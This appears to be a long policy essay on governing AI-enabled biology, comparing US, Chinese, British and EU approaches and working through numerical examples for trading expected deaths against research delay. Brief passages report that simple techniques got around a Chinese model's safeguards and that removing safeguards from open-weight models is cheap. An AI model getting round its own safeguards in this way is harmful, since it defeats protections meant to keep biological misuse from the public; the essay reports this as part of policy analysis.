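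These figures are good evidence that Chinese drug companies have become serious competitors, but they support the paper's stronger language less well. The licensing comparison compares a full year with a single quarter, in which a few large deals could shift the share, and 42 percent is not yet the "dominance" the staff describe. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so the United States still lists more than three times as many trials per person. The total may matter to a company deciding where it can recruit patients quickly, but the rate is more relevant to how readily patients can join a trial.

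The paper mentions in passing a figure more relevant to biosecurity. Foreign multinationals conducted only 14.3 percent of the trials in China in 2024, although their share had been rising since 2019. Faster and cheaper trials have evidently not drawn most of the world's drug research to China. This should somewhat reassure an official who fears that a short safety test would drive companies out, because China's advantage in speed and cost is already much larger than anything a three-week test would add to it.

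This reassurance is indirect, though, because the paper deals with rules on drug trials. A company that runs its trials in China to save time isn't escaping rules on pathogens or DNA orders. To measure the burden of a biosecurity rule, an analyst would have to identify the projects it delayed and find out what happened to them, which the NSCEB paper doesn't do.

The staff are candid about the limits of some of their evidence. They report a complaint that every innovative American biotechnology company has a Chinese "shadow" copying its work, but say they could not verify it and suggest that government auditors investigate. In a case study of the drug company 3SBio, they infer from the timing of its investments that the company had privileged access to state money, but acknowledge that official records do not show this link. However, they give no probability for the paper's conclusion that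 China's edge may soon become an insurmountable lead, and they do not say what would disprove it.

*U.S. vs. China*, published in June 2026 by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), is a table comparing what the two governments have done about the commission's recommendations on national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. It concludes that China "is actively running the NSCEB's playbook" and outpacing the United States.

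A government does well in this comparison by doing what the commission advised, so the table can't show whether the advice was good. The entries aren't always comparable either. Under data, the American column lists bills that members of Congress introduced in March 2026, and the Chinese column lists instructions in the new five-year plan, neither of which is a working database. Under infrastructure, the United States has put $400 million toward a network of pilot plants, none of them operating yet, while China has announced partnerships with 43 companies to build such plants. The table omits how many of the Chinese plants are running. Under investment, it lists about 1,800 Chinese government funds with fundraising goals of over $1.5 trillion, but these funds cover many industries besides biotechnology and may never spend that much.

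None of the five rows concerns biosecurity, even though the commission had asked for a new safety body in 2025. The regulation row comes closest, because one of the American bills would improve the assessment of risks from new technology. For China, that row covers only how quickly drugs reach patients. China could lead in every row and the table still wouldn't show whether it was better or worse protected against a laboratory accident, because the rows measure market strength rather than hazard.

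An overall lead can also hide large differences between fields. In *Pathogen as Policy*, Sobolik writes that American companies dominated in COVID-19 vaccines while the country depended on China for masks and gloves, and that by some measures its dependence for protective equipment was greater in 2025. Pandemic planners need to know about both the strength in vaccines and the dependence on China, which a single average score would not show.

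The harm that restraint does to science is harder to measure than the harm it does to companies. An expert interviewed for Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggested a form of managed access for the datasets most relevant to misuse. Axios also points out that much of the data held by drug companies is already private. New limits on public data would therefore fall mostly on universities and research institutes, whose losses don't appear in figures on licensing deals or market value. An official who relied on commercial comparisons alone would probably underestimate the harm a restriction does and misjudge who bears most of it.

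### Whether a state might seek biological weapons

Analysts who count a country's laboratories still have to infer what it intends to do with them. *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* (Biberman, 2024) notes that the genetic capabilities the United States and China are acquiring could serve peaceful, defensive or offensive ends. A defensive program has to study dangerous agents to make vaccines against them, so from outside it can look much like the start of an offensive one.

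Ambiguous evidence can raise suspicion without making it likely that a country is pursuing biological weapons. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is pursuing them, and then learns that its army is secretly funding research on pathogens. Suppose also that 90 percent of countries with biological weapons programs do this, but so do 30 percent of countries without them. Out of 100 countries with the same 10 percent starting chance, nine would have both a weapons program and the secret research, and 27 would have only the research. The chance that this country is pursuing weapons rises to nine in 36, or 25 percent, which is a good reason to investigate further, although the innocent explanation remains three times as likely.

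Analysts may also misjudge a rival by assuming that its leaders think as they do, an error known as mirror-imaging. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, people in the Soviet weapons program thought the announcement was a cover story, perhaps because they could not imagine their own government making such a promise sincerely. American analysts can make the opposite mistake and trust a Soviet or Chinese promise as much as they would an American one.

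Some errors come from assuming too much difference. The Straits Times reports that Z.AI held back its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of extra safety testing. An analyst who believed that Chinese developers always put speed first would not have expected this. Chinese readers also misjudge Americans. The editors who introduced the CNAS report on Huxiu told readers that the security threats it describes ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. Some of the report does concern market competition, but the virology score is a safety problem for China too, and a reader who takes the whole report for a commercial maneuver will miss that.

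One way to catch such mistakes is to have people act out a crisis and see where their advice diverges. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of ten such exercises that RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, called "Viral Uplift," someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

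Participants' recommendations consistently depended on a few judgments. They disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether it is better to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers. They also had to judge when a threat would deter a rival rather than provoke one, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

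Like other planning exercises, these can't show how likely their scenario is. They are also poor evidence of how Beijing would behave, because the question was how the United States should prepare. They are useful for showing which judgments an analysis should make explicit. Two advisers who disagree about restricting models may be relying on different guesses about substitutes for those models, and they can check those guesses. But if they disagree because one of them thinks a rival would see a restriction as a hostile act, more data on the models won't resolve the disagreement.

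Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of a rival's intentions, since an outbreak needs to be detected whether a state, a terrorist or a careless laboratory caused it.

A well-founded suspicion about a state's weapons program would matter mostly for policies other than the oversight of AI models. Checking users' identities may stop an individual, but a government with its own AI industry can train its own model, and its scientists already have laboratories. The suspicion is a reason to gather more intelligence, protect sensitive datasets from theft and stockpile countermeasures, but it adds little to the case for making American university researchers wait for access to models.

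### Where foreign rules leave gaps

The substitution example shows why foreign rules matter. If other countries adopt the same restriction, the delay grows longer, but if one large country refuses, misusers can go there. Analysts should look for both gaps and matches between countries' rules, since cooperation would be easiest where the rules already match.

Nobody seems to have a complete comparison for biological tools. The Global Risk Index leaves out which countries have rules that would cover the tools it rates. Manlangit and colleagues identify this as a second shortcoming, which their proposed policy dashboard is meant to address. Developers themselves have added few safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent, or about 11, had any safeguards.

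Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what happens in practice. China has biosecurity rules, but an analyst would want to know how strictly officials enforce them. Companies' statements about safety are an imperfect guide too. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 for testing, yet Anthropic reported that fairly simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so an independent group should repeat the test. Chinese analysts would also find gaps in US oversight, including privately funded research and most work done entirely on computers.

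China and the United States test AI models in more similar ways than the rhetoric about adversaries implies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The method, nearly all of which would be familiar to an American evaluator, examines what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. It covers biological threats, among other dangers.

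The Chinese framework's users left out AI systems that do biological research on their own, language models connected to biological tools, and large models trained on biological data, because no standard tests existed for them. Pannu and colleagues had found a similar lack of outside assessments of biological models in the West. The two governments could develop the missing tests together using harmless organisms, without either having to reveal what its most advanced models can do.

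## Ranking the aims when they conflict

Officials can support joint work on tests without deciding which aim matters more. They have to rank the aims only when the option that protects people best also slows domestic research or industry, and they can't settle that ranking by studying rivals.

A government can combine the aims in four ways. It can set a limit on harm and pursue advantage within it, or set a limit on lost advantage and protect people as well as that limit allows. It can also weight both aims on a single scale, or assign each aim to a separate body.

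Suppose that AI-enabled biology would cause 2,000 expected deaths over the next year without oversight (the chance of each event times its death toll, as before). The government has three options. Delay to domestic work is a crude but simple proxy for everything the country might lose to its rivals.

| Option | Expected deaths in the year | Delay to domestic work |
|---|---|---|
| A: strict oversight | 200 | 12 months |
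| B: light oversight | 600 | 2 months |
| C: no oversight | 2,000 | None |

### A limit on harm

If the government refuses to accept more than 500 expected deaths, only option A passes. If several options passed, the government would choose the one with the shortest delay. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security comes close to this rule. It says governance must at least address pandemic-scale harms, and beyond that it wants the benefits of AI preserved.

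This rule assumes that some level of harm is unacceptable whatever the country gains by allowing it. People accept such limits elsewhere. An aviation regulator, for example, doesn't let an airline skip inspections because a foreign competitor is taking its customers.

This rule considers only whether an option's deaths exceed the limit, not how far above or below it they are. An option that left 510 deaths and caused one month's delay would fail, so the government would choose A and accept 11 more months of delay to save 310 lives. But the rule gives no weight to further lives saved below the limit, so an option with 490 deaths and 11 months' delay would beat A, even though it would leave 290 more deaths to save one month. The limit itself also needs a justification. If it were 700 deaths instead of 500, B would pass and win, so people may argue for a particular limit because it favors the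 option they prefer.

### A limit on lost advantage

If the government instead refuses to accept more than three months' delay, B and C both meet the limit, and it chooses B because B results in fewer deaths. The Belfer Center comes close to this rule when it describes the policy challenge as fixing vulnerabilities "without sacrificing the technological dominance that strengthens U.S. national security."

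The rule makes most sense if a lost lead is very hard to regain, or if the lead itself keeps people safe. Both claims are doubtful for biotechnology as a whole, though the second is more plausible for vaccines and outbreak detection.

A tight limit can have absurd results. With a limit of one month, only C passes, and the government accepts 1,400 extra deaths to avoid a two-month delay. The rule also gives the companies that would bear the delay a lot of influence, since they know most about how long compliance takes and have a reason to exaggerate it. A company that persuaded officials that B would take four months would get no oversight.

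### A weighted sum

A weighted sum avoids these sharp edges by converting delay into deaths. Let w be the number of deaths that one month's delay counts for. The government then chooses the option with the lowest score:

Score = expected deaths + (w × months of delay)

A scores 200 + 12w, B scores 600 + 2w, and C scores 2,000. A has 400 fewer deaths than B but ten more months of delay, so it ranks above B only if a month of delay counts for less than 40 deaths. C has 1,400 more deaths than B but two fewer months of delay, so it ranks first only if a month of delay counts for more than 700 deaths.

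B therefore ranks first at any weight between 40 and 700. Officials who set the weight at 50 and at 600 disagree twelvefold about the value of a month, yet both can support B. This is a strength of the method, because people can often agree on a choice long before they agree on the values behind it.

A month of delay probably has no stable value in lives, although the weighted sum assumes it does. A company may lose little from the first month but lose its market in the twelfth. The weight also depends on whose deaths count. If only American deaths count, and Americans are 4 percent of the victims as assumed earlier, the switch from A to B comes at 1.6 deaths a month instead of 40. Because nobody can observe the right weight, officials can choose one that produces the option they already want. Publishing the weight before anyone scores the options would make that harder.

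The three rules also respond differently to errors in the risk estimate. The next table shows the example with all death tolls ten times lower or ten times higher. In the weighted sum, a month's delay counts as 100 deaths.

| Expected deaths without oversight | Limit of 500 deaths | Limit of 3 months' delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | C | B | C |
| 2,000 | A | B | B |
| 20,000 | None passes | B | A |

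All three rows fall within the range that Righetti gave for epidemics started by lone attackers and very small groups, so this much uncertainty is realistic. Under the limit on harm, the choice depends heavily on the estimate. At the lowest estimate, the country can do without oversight, and at the highest, no option meets the limit, so the government needs a fallback, such as choosing the option with the fewest deaths or stopping the work. The limit on delay leads to B at every estimate, even the highest, where A would save another 4,000 lives. This is a serious defect in a field where the estimates may change every year.

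### Delay also costs lives

So far, delay in the example has meant only lost national advantage, but patients also die waiting for delayed medicines. Suppose 50 die for each month of delay. A then leads to 800 deaths (200 from misuse and 600 from delayed medicines), and B leads to 700. An official who gives no weight to national advantage should now choose B.

The break-even is again 40 lives a month, but here whether delay does that much harm is partly a factual question. An analyst can estimate how many patients a delayed drug would have saved, though nobody can look up what a lead over China is worth. If delaying medicines causes 25 deaths a month, the lead only has to be worth more than another 15 lives a month for B to beat A.

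Officials should count the lives lost to delay first, then decide how much extra weight the country's lead in biology deserves. Otherwise they may count the same patients twice, once as victims of delay and again as part of the national interest. They should also leave out of the count any work that saves no lives soon, such as most work on biofuels.

### Separate bodies

A government can also avoid weighing its aims on a common scale by having one agency prevent harm and another promote industry. The United States did something like this with nuclear power in the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress replaced it with one agency for regulation and another for research.

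This arrangement works well when each body has its own policy tools. A safety agency can set testing rules while an industry ministry pays for laboratories, and neither needs the other's permission. Problems arise when both want to control the same rule. In the example, the safety agency wants A and the industry ministry wants C. If each can veto the other, they may agree on nothing, and the country ends up with C by default. If only the safety agency can act, the country gets A. The ranking then depends on who drafted the agencies' powers, perhaps years earlier and with another technology in mind. Someone above both agencies has to settle such disputes, and needs one of the other three rules to do so.

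The American testing center CAISI has the opposite arrangement. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directs it to evaluate AI models for biological and other security risks, and to assess adversaries' systems and the state of international AI competition. Much of the expertise overlaps, so combining the tasks saves effort. But when time is short, the center's managers have to decide which task to drop.

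### The ranking in American policy

Governments rarely announce which aim they put first. Their stated aims are some evidence, but a preamble can easily list both without ranking them. Budgets and binding duties are better evidence because they require someone to spend money. Even these can mislead, since a government may regulate whatever its existing laws make easiest to regulate.

In the action plan, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and says the United States and its allies must win. It also promises to prevent misuse and watch for unforeseen risks. Biosecurity is the final topic in the last of the plan's three parts, but its position is weak evidence of its priority.

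In its plan, the White House told agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment." A necessary safety rule could survive, but the White House gave no test for deciding which rules are necessary. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers and encourages open models, partly for their "geostrategic value." But for synthetic DNA, the White House asked for mandatory screening with real enforcement, which puts little burden on AI developers. These choices are consistent with limiting how much advantage in AI can be given up for protection, because the strongest protections are the ones that slow AI least.

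In September 2026, President Trump posted, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, the Homeland Security News Wire article that reports the post, replies that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. If so, a delay would shorten the American lead by less than the length of the delay. For example, if a 12-month delay at home held China back by nine months, the United States would lose only three months of its lead, and option A would stay within the three-month limit. The effect may be weaker in biology, where developers in many countries build their own tools.

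The staffing record is consistent with protection having been a low priority, at least until recently. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* cites an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, which found that a team of about 30 people coordinated federal work on biological security by the end of the Biden presidency. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the pandemic preparedness office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing." The new DNA screening policy of November 2026 partly supports that statement, although it came 15 months after the deadline.

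Measures against Chinese companies have multiplied. According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget must publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 18, and a pending bill would extend government screening to licensing deals. Officials sometimes call this kind of work biosecurity too. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* divides U.S. concerns into supply chains, competition and biosecurity. Its biosecurity category includes both Chinese access to Americans' genetic and health data and an unlicensed laboratory in California that held infectious agents. The laboratory could have started an outbreak, while the data may matter more for competition or surveillance, so readers of American policy have to check what a "biosecurity" measure would prevent.

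One major exception is the research policy of July 2026, which withholds federal money from certain dangerous experiments, even if they would help American science stay ahead. The United States therefore seems to put protection first in the laboratory but advantage first in AI. The difference may reflect convenience as much as principle, because the government can attach conditions to its own grants without a new law but has no similar leverage over most AI companies.

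Supporters of stricter AI rules often try to work within the administration's ranking. Hopkins argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a biological disaster, or a loss of public trust, could set back American dominance in AI. This is true, but it justifies less oversight than it may appear to. Suppose the 2,000 expected deaths come from a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that such a pandemic would halt American AI for five years. The expected setback is 60 months ÷ 5,000, or about nine hours. Nobody who cared only about the lead would accept even B's two-month delay to avoid it. The true figure is higher, because smaller incidents are likelier and could also damage public trust. Still, the main reason to prevent a pandemic is that it would kill people, and an argument that omits those deaths will usually justify too little oversight.

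### Britain pays for both aims

The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the country both resilient to biological threats and a world leader in responsible innovation by 2030. In October 2026 the government added a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with the AI Biosecurity Lab at its center. The announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the lab's mission as "to strengthen our biosecurity by harnessing frontier AI." The lab will be an independent nonprofit and will start with early detection of threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The government also wants it to make Britain the world leader in AI-enabled biosecurity. That ambition creates little conflict between the two aims, because a lead in detection and vaccines also protects people.

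On top of the government's £100 million, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. Credits are less useful than cash because the lab can't pay its biologists with them. They also give the lab a reason to build its work around two companies' products, which could become awkward if the lab found that a sponsor's model was dangerous.

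The AI Security Institute, a separate body, has the main job of testing models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same package includes £120 million more for the institute, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, lists an increase equal to the institute's for the Sovereign AI Fund, which supports areas such as robotics and advanced manufacturing. Reid describes the government's strategy as creating institutions outside existing departments, each dealing with a different aspect of AI. This arrangement of separate bodies with separate budgets is close to the fourth rule.

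Much larger sums go to biosecurity that has little to do with AI. In June 2025 the UK government's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which will be the country's main facility for animal disease. That is ten times the public money for the new lab. The spending suggests that ministers take outbreaks seriously whatever their cause. So does the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which warns that accidental releases remain a risk whether the research is peaceful or not.

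None of the October measures that Reid lists puts a new duty on AI developers, so Britain has not yet had to choose publicly between the aims. It would have to do so if the AI Security Institute found a dangerous biological capability in a model that a British company wanted to release.

### Europe exempts research

The European Union has gone further in imposing duties. Article 1 of the EU AI Act of 2024 commits it to a working single market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. As written, these aims resemble a policy for economic growth with a limit on harm.

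A developer's duties under the act depend on the kind of model. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The act's introductory text lists biological weapons among those risks. But the act does not apply to models that people develop and use solely for scientific research. The developer of a chatbot that can explain virology may therefore have heavy duties, while the developer of a specialized model that designs viral sequences has none under the act if the model is developed and used only for research.

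The exemption is hard to defend if protection is the only aim, since the specialized model could be the more dangerous of the two. But its stated reason is the freedom of science, which European lawmakers value for its own sake, so the exemption isn't evidence that Europe puts advantage over rivals first. Comparing only protection and advantage is too simple here, because a government can also limit protection out of respect for a right.

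### China puts state security first

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in 2021. Its first article, as published in Lexis China's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), lists the aim to "maintain state security" first. It then lists the prevention of biosecurity risks, people's life and health, biological resources and the environment, and the sound development of biotechnology. State security could mean protection from epidemics, foreign powers or domestic unrest, so listing it first does not determine how officials would treat a safety rule that hurt Chinese industry.

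The binding parts of the law are stricter than the list of aims suggests. Article 34 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's translation, prohibits biotechnology activities that may threaten public health, and the next article makes the organizations that do the work responsible for its safety. Neither provision mentions competitiveness. Taken literally, they would prohibit much ordinary virology, so the real limit depends on enforcement. Under Article 10, the central leading body for national security decides on and coordinates biosecurity work. This body sits above the individual ministries and can settle conflicts between them, but outsiders will seldom learn how it did so.

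Chinese policy on AI is softer. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document from a national standards committee, warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge about biological weapons through AI systems that look up documents as they answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training AI involves dual-use knowledge. One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training.

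A system of risk tiers could show how much danger China would accept for the sake of progress, but there is little evidence so far. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee as still "exploring risk grading methods." The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the committee has issued guidelines for grading AI security incidents, but these help officials respond after an incident. According to the same newsletter, a revision of China's Cybersecurity Law restated the commitment to both AI development and safety without adding binding duties for developers.

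China and the United States both have firm rules for dangerous laboratory work and much looser ones for the AI models that might assist it. Both governments also describe AI as a source of national strength, which is at least consistent with a reluctance to slow its development.

### Resilience as a way around the conflict

Some policies serve both aims, so a government can adopt them before ranking the aims. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, builds a strategy on this idea. Governments have traditionally tried to deter attackers by making attacks fail or by threatening punishment. The Belfer Center considers both increasingly insufficient against biological threats, and wants to convince adversaries that an attack would neither spread far nor bring them a strategic advantage.

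Its proposals cover the time before, during and after an outbreak. Laboratories would continually sequence the genetic material in wastewater, including material from unknown organisms, to detect an outbreak early. Investigators would have tools to determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who had made the agent. Private companies would form a reserve to provide laboratories, computers and factories in an emergency, much as American airlines provide aircraft to the military. Hospitals would have standing contracts for clinical trials, so that researchers could test a new drug without months of paperwork.

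Most of this would also help American industry. Sequencing networks and vaccine factories need customers in ordinary years, and the companies that run them would gain skills they could sell. Domestic drug production would reduce dependence on a rival, since China controls key starting materials for 94 percent of the amoxicillin supply, according to Mondaq. A shortage of antibiotics would hurt a country in a trade dispute as well as in an epidemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense listed similar investments after a meeting in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* presents biosecurity as a foundation for economic growth and proposes wastewater monitoring at airports, among other measures.

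Resilience can change which option a government should choose. Suppose better detection and faster vaccines cut deaths by 30 percent under every option in the example, to 140 under A, 420 under B and 1,400 under C. B now meets the limit of 500 deaths. Because B also causes less delay than A, a government with that limit can switch to B and save ten months of domestic work without relaxing its standard. A cut of 17 percent would be enough for the switch. C would need a cut of 75 percent, so resilience would have to be far more effective to replace oversight altogether.

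Resilience is limited because it reduces harm after prevention has failed. Under B, 420 people are still expected to die, and the chance that someone starts an outbreak may be no lower than before. A uniform 30 percent is also optimistic. If Nabi is right that engineered agents could get past defenses built for natural diseases, spending on resilience does the least good in the cases where AI increases the harm most.

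Deterrence also doesn't work on everyone. An accident has no perpetrator to deter, and someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may try even with a poor chance of success. States have more to lose, but they can hide their part in an attack. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) point out in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that the effects of biological weapons may be delayed or ambiguous and that it is often hard to identify who used them. They conclude that defenses that deny an attacker success are important but not enough on their own.

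The Belfer Center accepts that resilience needs prevention alongside it. It calls for mandatory biosecurity tests of advanced AI models before release, access controls on sensitive data and mandatory DNA screening, with tax credits and legal protections for companies that comply. It also says that innovation and security "are not competing objectives," though it concedes that regulation often has compliance costs. The claim is nearly right for wastewater monitoring. For a mandatory test that delays a new model, whether the claim is right depends on how long the test takes and how many dangerous models it catches. When a test is both slow and effective, officials must again choose between A and B.

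## Turning the aim into criteria

Even a government that has chosen light oversight must be able to tell a company whether the rules apply to its new model. Aims such as "prevent pandemics" or "stay ahead of China" are too broad to settle this, so the government needs criteria. Ideally, these are clear enough that two officials working independently would reach the same decision about the same model.

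### The parts of a criterion

The table sets out an invented criterion, the ten-point rule, for a government that puts pandemics first.

| Part | Ten-point rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Harm it tracks | An outbreak that spreads between people and could become a pandemic |
| Evidence that triggers it | With the tool, the share of people who complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks is at least 10 percentage points higher than with the internet and existing tools |
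| People it should stop | Individuals and small groups with some laboratory training and no state behind them |
| Duty it imposes | Managed access |
| Who decides | A government testing center, with a right of appeal |
| When it is reviewed | Every six months |

An official can check that a criterion follows from its aim by asking for the reason behind each part. For example, managed access makes sense here because a lone attacker will often fail an identity check. If the only reason for a part is that domestic companies will accept it, that part serves a different aim, which may be acceptable but should be stated openly. A government seeking a competitive advantage would rewrite nearly every row, starting by redefining the harm as the loss of its lead.

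The harm has to be something that a test can detect. RAND's August 2026 strategy against AI-enabled attacks, which lead author Steph Guerra discussed on a RAND podcast (2026), concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. That threshold makes sense for planning a country's defenses, since measures that work against the worst case should also help against smaller ones. It would make a poor legal trigger, because a pandemic that killed 10 million people would fall below it, and no test of an AI model can show whether a virus would kill 10 million people or 70 million.

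The evidence is harder to specify. As Righetti points out, a worrying score on a capability test isn't enough to determine how much the overall risk of an attack has risen. Righetti's method estimates that rise from the score, but an agency can't repeat the exercise for every new model. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a Paris workshop recommended "if–then" thresholds, which trigger a safeguard when a measurable indicator passes a set level, even though nobody has calculated the full risk.

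Even a simple indicator can require a large trial to measure. Suppose 30 percent of people complete the stand-in tasks without the tool. A trial would need about 360 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the Active Site trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trial with 250 people in each group might find a rise of 6 percentage points, give or take 8.

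Given that result, the ten-point rule covers the model if the developer must rule out a 10-point rise, but not if the testing center must prove one. Anthropic once used the first standard. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for them. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company said it was hard to treat such thresholds as red lines, because biological tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one.

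That difficulty affects some duties more than others. A quick identity check does little damage if the model turns out to be harmless, so being unable to rule out danger is reason enough to require one. A permanent ban on a model would need stronger evidence.

Pannu and colleagues want thresholds and the matching safeguards set in advance, and they want developers to disclose the safeguards before training a model. Setting the thresholds early matters because once the results are in, everyone knows who will lose if the thresholds are read strictly. Pannu and colleagues also want developers and policymakers to update the thresholds regularly.

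### Lists of pathogens

The oldest kind of criterion is a list. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has a listed virus. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists remain useful for controlling whole organisms, for example in law enforcement and export controls.

They think lists work poorly for AI models because modern biotechnology increasingly uses parts of some organisms to give others new traits. A dangerous combination may contain no listed organism. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that future design tools could help attackers develop novel pathogens and evade existing safeguards, which would leave more threats off the lists. Lists can also make officials complacent, since anything unlisted appears safe.

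A list can also be too broad. A chatbot that refused every question naming a listed disease would turn away doctors who treat that disease.

### Capabilities

A capability criterion is based on what a model enables people to do, whichever organism they start with. Pannu and colleagues prefer this approach because it is more closely tied to the harm. Capabilities are difficult to test, however. Evaluators can give a chatbot written questions, but a genome model can't answer questions in English, so they have to give it computational tasks. Evo 2's evaluators reused an existing scientific benchmark.

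Testing dangerous designs in a laboratory is risky, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless stand-ins. These tests are useful only to the extent that skill with the stand-in carries over to the dangerous case.

A threshold's wording can also be ambiguous. Pannu and colleagues describe an early Anthropic threshold as "25% in accuracy" on advanced weapon-related questions, compared with using Google alone. If people scored 40 percent with Google, a relative gain of 25 percent would bring them to 50 percent, while a gain of 25 percentage points would bring them to 65. Outsiders couldn't check the questions either, because Anthropic had not disclosed them. Some companies keep such tests secret because the contents could be dangerous, and Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers and governments could share them.

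### Computing power

The 2023 US reporting rule avoided these problems by counting operations. A developer can estimate the count before training starts. For most large models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of units of training data. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion letters of DNA, needs about 6 × 10²² operations and would have fallen below the reporting threshold of 10²³. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on the same data, needs 1.2 × 10²³, so its developer would have had to report it, although no one thinks that danger begins somewhere between those two sizes.

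The rule would have covered a large model trained on crop data but not a small one trained on carefully chosen pathogen data. It also applied only to models trained *primarily* on biological sequences, and the threshold for other models was 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of them on biological data, would not have had to report anything, even though the training on biological data alone used fifty times the biological threshold.

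Any fixed limit also goes out of date. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a model just under the limit could do what once took eight times the computing power. The 2023 rule still had a use before it was revoked, because counting operations is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The count would have been a bad reason to restrict a model, but the rule required only a report.

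### Intended use and access

Intended use is hard to apply as a criterion, though it sounds like the fairest one because it would leave honest scientists alone. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* that DNA suppliers and regulators cannot easily tell whether someone designed a sequence for a safe purpose. They propose a tamper-evident record of how a sequence was designed. The technical parts already exist. In their view, the larger obstacles are that no institution is ready to run the system, that the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and that few people could review the records.

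Even a perfect record would show only what someone did with the software, not why, and a person planning an attack could enter "vaccine research" as the purpose. Intended use is also a poor criterion when the aim includes preventing accidents, because a scientist who causes an accident did not intend harm.

A criterion based on access concerns who can obtain a model, and it matters most for open-weight models. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which Guerra's team found that several open-weight models were roughly comparable to the leading models in capability, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost." Because many users can remove these safeguards, evaluators should test open-weight models without them.

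Access can't be the only criterion, though, because a harmless program remains harmless even if everyone can download it. Access is more useful for deciding how strict to be with a capable model, and developers already use it this way. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had kept protein design and other research biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model.

### Scoring severity and skill

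A capability test still has to distinguish a small danger that many people could create from a large one that only a few could. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, published in February 2026, scores a change to a virus on two axes, the severity of the change and the capability an actor would need to make it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that severity runs from 1 to 5, and each step means ten times as many deaths. The second axis rates who could make the change, from 1 (only a leading state laboratory) to 5 (someone with basic training), and each step means ten times as many people. Assessors would score each change twice, with and without the AI tool. If the tool moved a change from 1 to 3 on the second axis, a hundred times as many people could make it, which is a rough measure of uplift.

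The assessor should add the two scores, because each step stands for a factor of ten. A very severe change within reach of a few laboratories would then score 5 + 1 = 6, and a moderate change within reach of many more people would also score 3 + 3 = 6. Multiplying the scores, as many risk charts do, would give 5 and 9, which would rank the moderate change well above the severe one for no good reason.

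Assessors should show the two scores side by side, because even a correctly calculated total hides a difference that officials need to see. The first change calls for attention to states and the second for identity checks. The scores also rest on expert judgment, and the virologists who predicted the Active Site results were far off. Assessors should therefore record their reasons so that others can correct a score when new evidence arrives.

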